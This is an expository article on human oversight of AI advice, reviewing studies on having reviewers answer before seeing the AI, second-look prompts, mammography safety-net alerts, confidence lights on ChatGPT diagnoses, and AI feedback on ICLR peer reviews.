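A little arithmetic shows how much depends on people holding on to their conclusions. Take the yes-or-no cases that the AI gets wrong. Let $u_W$ be the reviewer's accuracy on them before seeing the verdict, and let $k$ be the share of those correct first answers that the reviewer keeps. Then the reviewer's final accuracy on those cases is roughly

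$$a_W \approx u_W\,k.$$

The formula leaves out wrong first answers because they match the AI's wrong verdict, so the reviewer has little reason to change them. Answering first can therefore raise the share of AI errors caught to the reviewer's own accuracy on those cases, but not much above it. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer got 60 of the AI's 100 errors right when working alone and 30 when shown the AI's verdict. If that reviewer answered first, got the same 60 right and then switched to the AI's verdict on half of them, only 30 would still be right.

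A reviewer who never changed a first answer would do worse than the reviewer who often defers, getting 780 of the 1,000 cases right instead of 885. Reviewers need to change only their wrong answers, but when they disagree with the AI, they don't know whether their own answer is wrong.

### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested 199 online workers on photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

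The researchers tested three forcing designs. In one, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise. In another, the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds, during which participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image. In the mildest, participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Some participants worked without AI.

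The table gives results for picking the ingredient to remove.

| | Correct on all questions | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Immediate suggestion and explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. Participants still recovered fewer than half of the correct answers they had lost because of the AI's bad suggestions. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

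Overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was right on three-quarters of questions, and the averages in the table imply that people's accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain on the AI's errors. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. The experiment therefore supports forcing when a reviewer's main job is to catch errors, but not when it is to get as many cases right as possible.

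Participants rated the forcing designs more complex than the designs with immediate suggestions (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system often, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people who trusted and liked the system less did better when it was wrong. That could mean that effective designs are unpleasant, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest, or that people who distrust an AI follow it less. A researcher interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expected professionals in medicine and law to tolerate such friction better than consumers, who tend to abandon demanding systems.

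Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing mainly helped high scorers. Among them, over-reliance when picking the ingredient to remove fell from 77% to 57%. The fall among low scorers, from 50% to 37%, was not statistically significant. But when the AI was wrong, correct answers rose by similar amounts in both groups, 21 points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers. High scorers' larger benefit was clearer on the full task, where their accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, while low scorers' rose from 3% to 6%.

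### What kind of step helps

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting 30 seconds. Later researchers varied what people had to do in the required step.

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested deliberately incomplete explanations, so that people would have to work out the rest. In one study, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Each person saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as better than no explanation but worse than showing the complete solution. If the effort of filling gaps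 were what protected people, partial explanations should have worked best. A complete solution may have helped more because it made the mistake easier to see.

The content of a question seems to matter too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, answered a forcing question, and rated the work again. One group answered a question about what the AI had assumed in choosing a step, another about what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, and a third answered both. A control group just clicked "Proceed" instead.

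The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental workload. Asking both questions had no clear advantage and may have been worse. But participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, which is a reason not to choose between designs based on users' preferences. The experiment tested reflection on an AI's answer rather than an independent first judgment, because everyone saw the AI's work before answering.

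Requiring extra effort from people can also bring no added benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that warns people when a chatbot is steering them, and tested it on 150 participants. Without the tool, participants followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of steering lowered this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either of the other rates. With only 30 people per group, the trial can't show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective, but it gives no reason to require one.

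In a psychiatric study by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026, *Scientific Reports*), 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence with biased AI recommendations. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the three forcing designs tested reduced the influence of the bias, and they failed particularly among people low in need for cognition. Participants may have shared the AI's bias, in which case answering first would not protect them because they would tend to agree with its recommendations anyway. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people assign to language models, also cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

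### Whether the clinician or the AI should go first

Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they answered before seeing an algorithm's recommendation. In Kunar's search experiment, described earlier, people also did better when they looked first. This order may especially suit searching, because a person who looks through the whole image before seeing the computer's cues has a chance to find targets that the computer failed to mark.

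A trial with physicians found no such advantage. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for collaborative diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed if they wished, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. For both groups, the system could also produce a summary comparing and criticising the clinician's and the AI's diagnoses.

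Clinicians who saw the AI's answer first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing the AI's answer and 82% after. The three-point difference in final scores could be chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

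This result is less surprising because the AI alone had a median score of 89.5%, so clinicians who deferred to it usually gained. In the group that answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the clinician saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The trial shows that answering first can lead to lower scores than seeing the AI's answer first when the AI is much more accurate than the person, possibly because people keep some of their wrong answers. It doesn't show which order is better for catching the AI's mistakes, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors and did not report separately on cases where the AI was wrong.

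Asking clinicians to answer first also created a practical problem in the trial, because these clinicians pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 preprint of the trial, reports that the researchers instructed the model to complete its own analysis before considering the clinician's, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A clinician could easily mistake this overlap for confirmation from a second opinion. A safer design would have the AI produce and store its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer.

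### A trial with a failing AI

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer should help most when a trusted AI starts making mistakes. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students in Germany. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal. Before starting, they read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests.

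The researchers chose the AI's recommendations themselves and made them worse with each block of ten recordings. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, and the sound and the picture of the sound wave came from different recordings, as a further sign that the system had broken down.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before hearing each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence before seeing the recommendation. They could then replay the recording and change their answer.

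The final column of this table was calculated rather than observed, and shows how often the AI would disagree with a physician who is right 80% of the time if the two made errors independently.

| Block | AI correct | Normal sounds called abnormal | Abnormal sounds called normal | Expected disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 of 10 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 3 | 1 | 4.4 of 10 |
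| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 | 5.0 of 10 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 | 5 | 8.0 of 10 |

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants did worse than the AI in the first block. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than people did without it, judging by the initial answers from the group that answered before seeing the AI's. In the last block, accuracy was 52% in that group and 65% in the group that saw the AI's answer first.

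That 13-point gap is only weak evidence that answering first does harm. It is little more than one recording per person, with 24 people in each group. In a simple test using the published averages and standard deviations, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The effect of order did change significantly across the four blocks, but the groups' overall averages were close, so those who answered first probably did slightly better earlier on. The trial still gives good reason to doubt that answering first offers strong protection against a failing AI.

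### Why people gave up correct answers

Participants who answered first reasoned well enough, and the accuracy of their first answers did not decline significantly across the four blocks, even when the picture no longer matched the sound. But the results contradicted the claim that people hold on to sound conclusions. After seeing the AI's wrong recommendations, these participants changed enough correct answers to end up less accurate than they started.

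Given what they had been told about the AI, changing an answer was often reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If the two disagree on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is the one that is right is

$$\frac{0.96 \times 0.20}{0.96 \times 0.20 + 0.04 \times 0.80} \approx 86\%.$$

A physician who believed the stated accuracy should therefore usually have switched. But by the third block the AI was right only half the time, and the same calculation gives 20%. The mistake was to keep believing the 96% figure, and recording a first answer does not by itself correct that belief.

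It could have done so indirectly, because people who answer first can see how often the AI contradicts them. Based on the figures in the table, disagreements would have risen from about a quarter of cases to most cases. Yet after the experiment, only three people in each group mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 33% of those who answered first said they had noticed lower reliability, compared with 42% of the others.

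Participants seem to have taken the disagreements partly as evidence against their own judgment. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, confidence in their initial answers fell even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues report that confidence fell faster than trust in the AI, meaning that the drop in confidence was detectable by the third block and the drop in trust only by the fourth. The total falls were similar. Across both groups, confidence after seeing the recommendation fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03, also on a five-point scale.

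Schlicker and colleagues call this explanation tentative, and the design leaves room for others. The blocks always came in the same order, and no group worked with an AI that stayed reliable, so tiredness could explain some of the lost confidence. The mismatch between sound and picture makes the last block hard to interpret, but it can't explain a drop that had already appeared in the third. The AI's collapse within 40 recordings was also extreme. A real system might decline slowly or fail only for certain patients, which would probably be harder to notice. Participants also had none of the other information a doctor would have at the bedside. That information might have given them more reason to stand by their answers.

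The results suggest that reviewers' first answers could also be used to monitor the AI. An interface that stores them can count how often they differ from the AI's answers, and a sudden rise would alert the hospital or the developer even if no individual physician noticed a problem. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that these organisations are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction. The count would not show whether the AI or the reviewers had changed, so someone would need to investigate.

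### Colorado's rule on scores seen before a decision

Stored first answers may also become useful as legal evidence. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI in consequential decisions, such as hiring, with a new version (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The law covers technology that an organisation uses to "materially influence" such a decision (Colorado Attorney General, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026). Even slight influence can count, because the law includes any output that is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, objected that this threshold is much lower than California's, under which technology must "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making to be covered.

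The Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the parts that affect hiring. Rule 6.2 presumes that an AI output materially influenced a decision if the output is something like a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut the presumption, the employer needs evidence, such as evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. The employer can also point to decisions that went against the AI's output.

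In one example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores during the decision, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. According to Staney, a manager who hired the top name on a ranked list would have no such defence.

The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules are not yet final, and a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. The presumption concerns only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the employer discriminated. If the law applies, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days and can ask for a human review, in which AI may not assist.

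On the quoted wording, having the manager judge candidates before seeing their scores would not avoid the presumption if the manager can still revise that judgment, because the manager would see the scores while still deciding. An employer could probably avoid it by revealing the scores only after the decision is final, but then they could serve only as a later check. Hiding the numbers but listing candidates in order of score probably wouldn't avoid it, because the order is itself a ranking.

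Judging first could still help an employer rebut the presumption. If the manager records a time-stamped assessment before seeing the score and notes which materials they had read, that record is direct evidence of an independent review. It would be less convincing if the manager regularly changed the assessment to match the score. In the heart-sound trial, many of the physicians changed correct answers in this way. An employer that keeps both the first and final judgments can measure how often its managers do this, and so can a regulator who obtains the records.

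## Prompting a second look at a particular case

A second-look prompt flags a particular case for the reviewer to re-examine, and the reviewer can keep their first decision. This saves effort compared with asking reviewers to judge every case before seeing the AI's answer, which takes as much effort on easy cases as on hard ones.

Prompting reviewers to look at a case again helps only if their first decisions are wrong often enough and they can tell their mistakes from their correct decisions on the second look. People usually gain when they choose to change their own answers, but often don't when they are told to reconsider. In the largest field study, radiologists in German breast screening saw alerts on scans they had called unsuspicious, and 204 cancer diagnoses followed. Nobody knows how many of those cancers the programme would have found without the alerts.

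### Before or after the decision

A system can mark a case when it displays the AI's answer, for example with the words "check this one closely" or a red light beside the recommendation. This cue can prevent a mistake before the reviewer commits to a decision. But the system has to choose which cases to mark before the reviewer decides, so it marks many that the reviewer would have got right anyway.

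Alternatively, the system can wait for the reviewer's decision before prompting a second look, so that the prompt can depend on the decision. In breast screening, for example, the software can skip the prompt if the radiologist has already called the scan suspicious. The system also records the decision before and after the prompt, so a hospital can count how many changes were improvements, which isn't possible when a cue arrives with the AI's answer because there is no earlier decision to compare.

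Waiting has drawbacks too, because the reviewer then has an answer to defend, and an alert that appears only when the AI disagrees reveals the AI's opinion. Some reviewers will re-examine the case, and others will simply defer to the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes both reactions among radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Residents who changed a mammogram's category were split fairly evenly between those who noticed something they had overlooked, those who trusted the AI more than themselves, and those with other or unclear reasons. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

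### The gain from one prompt

Suppose that the reviewer's first decision in a prompted case is wrong with probability $p$. On a second look, the reviewer changes a wrong decision with probability $a$ and a right one with probability $b$. For yes-or-no decisions, the average gain in accuracy per prompt is

$$G = p\,a - (1-p)\,b.$$

The first term counts the mistakes corrected and the second counts the correct decisions made wrong. With more than two options, $a$ should include only changes from a wrong answer to the right one.

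Take a reviewer who changes 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. That sounds like good judgment, but it isn't always enough.

| First decisions that were wrong ($p$) | Mistakes corrected per 100 prompts | Correct decisions spoiled per 100 prompts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| 14.3% | 8.6 | 8.6 | 0 |
| 20% | 12 | 8 | +4 |

The prompt breaks even at $p = b/(a+b)$, which here is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. If a reviewer changes right and wrong decisions equally often, the prompt helps only when $p$ exceeds 50%, and the organisation could then do better by reversing every first decision.

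Whether prompting a second look helps depends on the error rate among the prompted cases, which can be much higher than the reviewer's overall error rate if the system chooses well. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer who saw the AI's verdicts decided 115 cases wrongly. Prompting a second look at all 1,000 would correct 69 of those mistakes but introduce about 89 new ones, leaving about 20 more mistakes overall. If the system instead picked out 200 cases containing 60 of the mistakes, the prompts would correct 36 and introduce 14, leaving 22 fewer mistakes overall.

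Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they seldom are. Let $H_1$ be the harm avoided by correcting a wrong decision, $H_2$ the harm done by spoiling a right one, and $c$ the cost of the reviewer's time, all in the same units. The value of a prompt is then

$$V = p\,a\,H_1 - (1-p)\,b\,H_2 - c.$$

If we ignore the time it takes, the prompt at $p = 10\%$ is worthwhile when correcting a mistake matters more than 1.5 times as much as spoiling a correct decision. The break-even value of $p$ is 14% when the two matter equally. It falls to 1.6% if correcting a mistake matters ten times as much, and rises to 33% if spoiling a correct decision matters three times as much. The same prompt might therefore help after a radiologist clears a scan but do harm after a caseworker approves a benefit, even if both reviewers revise equally well.

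The calculation treats $a$ and $b$ as fixed, but they will change as reviewers learn how often the prompts are right. Alert fatigue can lower both.

### How well people revise their own answers

Exams offer a simple way to test whether people revise well. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues examined the multiple-choice papers of 1,561 psychology students for signs of changed answers. Of 3,291 changes, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another. The students gained about half a mark each. In a review of earlier research, none of 33 studies found that people lowered their scores by changing answers.

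Yet about three in four students believe that changing an answer is likely to hurt their score. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005) attributes this partly to regret. Students blame themselves more for abandoning a correct answer than for sticking with a wrong one, and they remember the first kind of mistake better. Reviewers who share this belief may resist prompts to reconsider that would help them.

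The exam results don't give $a$ and $b$ directly, because those depend on how many first answers were right. If a quarter of first answers had been wrong, the students would have been about six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one, which matches the ratio of 0.6 to 0.1 in the example above. But the students changed only about two answers each, so both probabilities were probably much lower than in the example.

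More importantly, the students chose which answers to change, presumably ones they had come to doubt. Their doubts seem to have been a useful sign of error. In PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*, a researcher describes asking students to mark each answer as "known" or a "guess". On the questions that caused the most uncertainty, their first answers were wrong more than half the time. A review system could collect similar ratings and prompt second looks at the decisions reviewers are least sure of.

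The results are weaker when somebody else tells people to reconsider. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students made a diagnosis and then had to think of alternatives. They kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. When they changed it, they were as likely to abandon a correct diagnosis as to correct a wrong one, so the exercise didn't improve their accuracy overall. Thinking of more alternatives didn't help them correct their mistakes.

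Physicians' average diagnostic accuracy rose from 22% to 26% in *Think Twice*, an experiment in which they returned to difficult cases after giving an initial diagnosis. One group received no further instructions, while the other three looked for evidence that supported their diagnosis, evidence that contradicted it, or both. The four groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

That is a small gain when 78% of the first diagnoses were wrong. If the physicians never abandoned a correct diagnosis, they corrected only about 5% of their wrong ones. Even if they abandoned half of their correct diagnoses, they corrected about 19% of the wrong ones, far below the 60% assumed in the example. A doctor who lacks the knowledge to diagnose a case at first will often still lack it on a second look.

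### Why a second opinion from oneself adds little

Research on numerical estimates helps explain these small gains. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people general-knowledge questions and then unexpectedly asked for a second guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the improvement was larger when the guesses were three weeks apart. Averaging cancels some of the random error in each guess, but it can't correct an error caused by a mistaken belief that affects both.

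*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed nearly 1.2 million entries to a Dutch casino chain's competitions, in which visitors guessed how many small objects filled a large container. Many visitors entered more than once. Averaging one person's two guesses reduced the squared error by 16–18% when they were made at the same time and by about 30% when they were more than five weeks apart. People chose when to guess again, so the delay may not have caused the whole difference. An earlier replication of Vul and Pashler's experiment also found no benefit from delay. Even an average of many guesses by one person was barely better than an average of two people's guesses, which suggests that a different person's opinion is usually more useful than a second look by the same person.

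Careful instructions might make the second guess more independent of the first. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events and then to date each one again. Half of the students had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and decide whether it was too high or too low before giving the second. Averaging a student's two estimates reduced error by 4.1 percentage points with these instructions and by 0.3 points without them. Averaging a student's estimate with another student's reduced it by 7.1 points.

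The second estimates in the group with special instructions were not reliably better than the first. Most of the benefit came from averaging, which is impossible when the only answers are yes and no. A form that asked for the probability of cancer, for example, could average a radiologist's two answers automatically. That would help because people average their own estimates less often than they should, as van Dolder and van den Assem note. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) also studied when people combine their estimates and when they try to pick the better one, in *Think Twice and Then*.

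The effect of the wording is also disputed. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, questioned whether the special instructions worked, and Herzog and Hertwig (2013) defended them in a reply. Later experiments by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, add to the doubts. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing*, all participants made two guesses about quantities such as the share of people who prefer Indian to Mexican food. Before the second guess, half had to say whether their first was too high or too low. Their second guesses were more extreme than the other half's and less likely to move in the right direction.

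Herzog and Hertwig also asked students whether their first estimate was too high or too low, but only after asking them to think of reasons. Perhaps thinking of reasons kept the students from overreacting, though no experiment described here isolates that step. Until someone tests the wording on review decisions, "please look at this case again" seems safer than "how was your first decision wrong?", because the second implies there is a mistake to find.

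### An alert in German breast screening

Prompts in real systems usually supply new information as well as a request to look again. The largest study of such a prompt is PRAIM, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany from July 2021 to February 2023.

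In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In PRAIM, each radiologist could use ordinary software or an AI-supported viewer from Vara, a company that employs some of the study's authors.

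Vara's viewer tagged scans that the AI classified as clearly normal. It also had a "safety net" for the roughly 1.5% of scans that the AI classified as highly suspicious. The radiologist first read such a scan without any marks. If the radiologist called it unsuspicious, an alert appeared and the viewer marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then accept the AI's suggestion or keep the original reading.

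Each of 260,739 women had her scan read by at least one radiologist who used the viewer. The AI's score crossed the alert threshold for 3,959 of them, but only 2,233 scans triggered a visible alert, because the alert did not appear when the radiologist had already called the scan suspicious.

| Stage | Women | Number per cancer diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert appeared | 2,233 | 10.9 |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 5.3 |
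| Programme recalled the woman | 541 | 2.7 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 1 |

Each cancer diagnosis therefore took about 11 alerts and fewer than three recalls. About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. The alerts also added reading time. The median reading took 99 seconds when the safety net was involved and 30 seconds for scans on which the AI gave no assessment. If the alert caused the whole difference, it added about 13 minutes of reading per cancer, excluding consensus conferences. The true figure may be lower, because scans that an AI rates as highly suspicious might take longer to read anyway.

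The radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alerts, or 52%. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues had earlier simulated this design in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). They assumed that radiologists would always follow the safety net, which let them avoid modelling how people respond to it. In the simulation, the AI system as a whole raised radiologists' sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) by 1.0 point. A hospital could not expect exactly those gains if its radiologists rejected half of the alerts.

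PRAIM also shows why the formula needs to weigh missed cancers and unnecessary recalls differently. The calculation here counts each recall as a changed decision and assumes for now that nobody would have recalled these women without the alert. On that basis, the alert corrected 204 wrong decisions and made 337 right ones wrong, because 337 of the recalled women did not have cancer. Per alert, accuracy fell by about six percentage points. But leaving time aside, the alert was worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than 1.65 times as harmful as recalling a healthy woman. Most people would probably put that ratio far higher.

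### How many cancers the alert added

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise". The study can't establish that number, for several reasons.

For 152,970 women in the AI group, or 59%, only one of the two radiologists used the viewer. The other read the scan without seeing the alert and could have sent it to a consensus conference anyway. In a study of 805,206 women described by Diagnostic Imaging, only the second reader found 627 of the 7,055 detected cancers, or about 9%. If a colleague would have caught half of the 204 cancers credited to the alert in PRAIM, the alert added only 102, or one for about every 22 alerts.

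Radiologists may also have done the first reading less carefully because of the safety net. A radiologist who knows that an alert will appear if the AI disagrees has less reason to study a doubtful area before clearing the scan. Radiologists who read hundreds of scans a week, most of them normal, may become careless even though Hawk-Eye did not have that effect on tennis umpires. If a radiologist missed a cancer on a hurried first reading and found it after the alert, it would count among the 204, even if the same radiologist would have found it without the AI.

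Scans were also not assigned to the AI viewer at random. Radiologists could see in their worklist which scans had a "normal" tag, and some read those in Vara's viewer before switching to other software for the rest. Scans in the comparison group were therefore more likely to show cancer. Eisemann and colleagues changed their planned analysis to correct for this by comparing scans that had similar AI predictions and were read by the same pairs of radiologists.

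After that correction, the programme detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI viewer and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls fell slightly, from 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000, possibly by chance. The 204 cancers are about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the alert could plausibly account for most of the increase. But the estimate covers the whole viewer, including the "normal" tags, and the increase of one cancer per 1,000 is uncertain, with a range of 0.3 to 1.7.

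Finding a cancer also doesn't always help the patient. Of the 204 diagnoses that followed an alert, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells remain inside a milk duct. DCIS made up 17% of diagnoses in the comparison group. Some DCIS would never have become invasive, and treating those cases does harm without benefit. Other cancers among the 204 might have been found at the next screening, in which case the alert led to an earlier diagnosis.

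It is also unclear how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer, because most had no further tests at the time. At least 9% of the 2,233 first readings were wrong, but the true $p$ could be higher. Without it, nobody can calculate $a$, the share of missed cancers that the alert led radiologists to correct. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine these women's outcomes after two to three years.

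A randomised trial could measure the alert's effect directly by computing the alert for every scan, withholding it from a random half and counting the cancers that emerge over the next few years. Part of this is already possible, because PRAIM's software also scored the comparison group without showing the results, and 3,140 of those scans crossed the alert threshold. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised more than 100,000 women. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports that the AI arm had 12% fewer cancers emerging between screenings than the arm with standard double reading. But MASAI used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, so it doesn't show what an alert after the radiologist's decision achieves.

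### A traffic light beside ChatGPT's advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team in Lahore has tested whether a cue shown with the AI's answer can reduce the harm from AI errors. Their 2025 trial, described earlier, found that physicians scored about 14 points lower when some of ChatGPT's recommendations contained deliberate errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

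The control group could open the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a numerical rating and a coloured light for the particular recommendation. The trial's registration at ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains how the light worked. Three AI models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the system averaged the ratings:

- **Red** meant that the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests.
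- **Orange** meant that it was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- **Green** meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Oddly, this rule turns more of ChatGPT's recommendations red for the same confidence ratings when ChatGPT does better on the standard tests. The three raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 had also produced the advice.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who scored the answers did not know which group each physician was in. This is good evidence that the package helped under these conditions, though the benefit could be small. The gain is about half the size of the loss in the 2025 trial, but the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT, so the comparison doesn't show that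 the cues reversed half of that loss.

The trial had only two groups, so it can't separate the effects of the stated accuracy and the coloured light, and neither has been tested alone. The light seems the more likely cause, because it distinguishes good recommendations from bad ones, while the stated accuracy is the same for every case. Stating the accuracy could backfire. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who had read that the AI was 96% accurate kept changing correct answers to match it after it began to fail. Half of the recommendations in Qazi's trial were wrong, so a test score well above 50% would have given physicians too favourable an impression of the advice they received.

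A red light on a good recommendation may lead the physician to spend time on needless checks or abandon a correct diagnosis, while a green light on a bad one gives false reassurance when scepticism is most useful. The overall gain of 7.6 points doesn't measure how often either error happened.

Suppose that physicians catch 30% of the AI's errors with no light, 50% when the light is red and 10% when it is green. If the light turns red for 80 errors out of 100, they catch 42 instead of 30. If it turns red for only 30, they catch 22, fewer than with no light. Under these assumptions, the light must turn red for more than half of the AI's errors to help physicians catch more of them.

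This test was probably easier to pass in the trial than it would be in ordinary practice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the models that rated the advice had not produced them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, whatever caused the mistake may also cause it to rate the advice highly, and models from other companies may be wrong in the same way. A trial using ChatGPT's natural errors would show how well the light works when the raters are more likely to miss them.

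### AI comments on peer reviews

AI can also prompt people to revise work they have already written. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI conference, relied on researchers to review the 11,603 papers submitted for its 2025 meeting. Authors at such conferences often complain of short, vague reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system to comment on ICLR reviews and tested it in a randomised study.

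The system looked for three problems: vague or unjustified criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It used five instances of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two wrote comments independently, and the others merged them, removed inaccurate or petty ones, and formatted the result. The comments also had to pass automatic tests, such as one that checked whether they merely restated the review. The system was not given the reviewers' scores and did not suggest new criticisms of the paper.

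The system's comments appeared about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, and were visible only to the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs. The reviewer could edit the review or ignore the comments, which played no part in deciding whether to accept the paper. For instance, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system generated a comment that the paper appeared to include results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

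Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 reviews to receive feedback and 22,364 to receive none. The system posted comments on 18,946 of the reviews selected for feedback. The rest either needed no comment or had comments that failed the automatic tests. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group.

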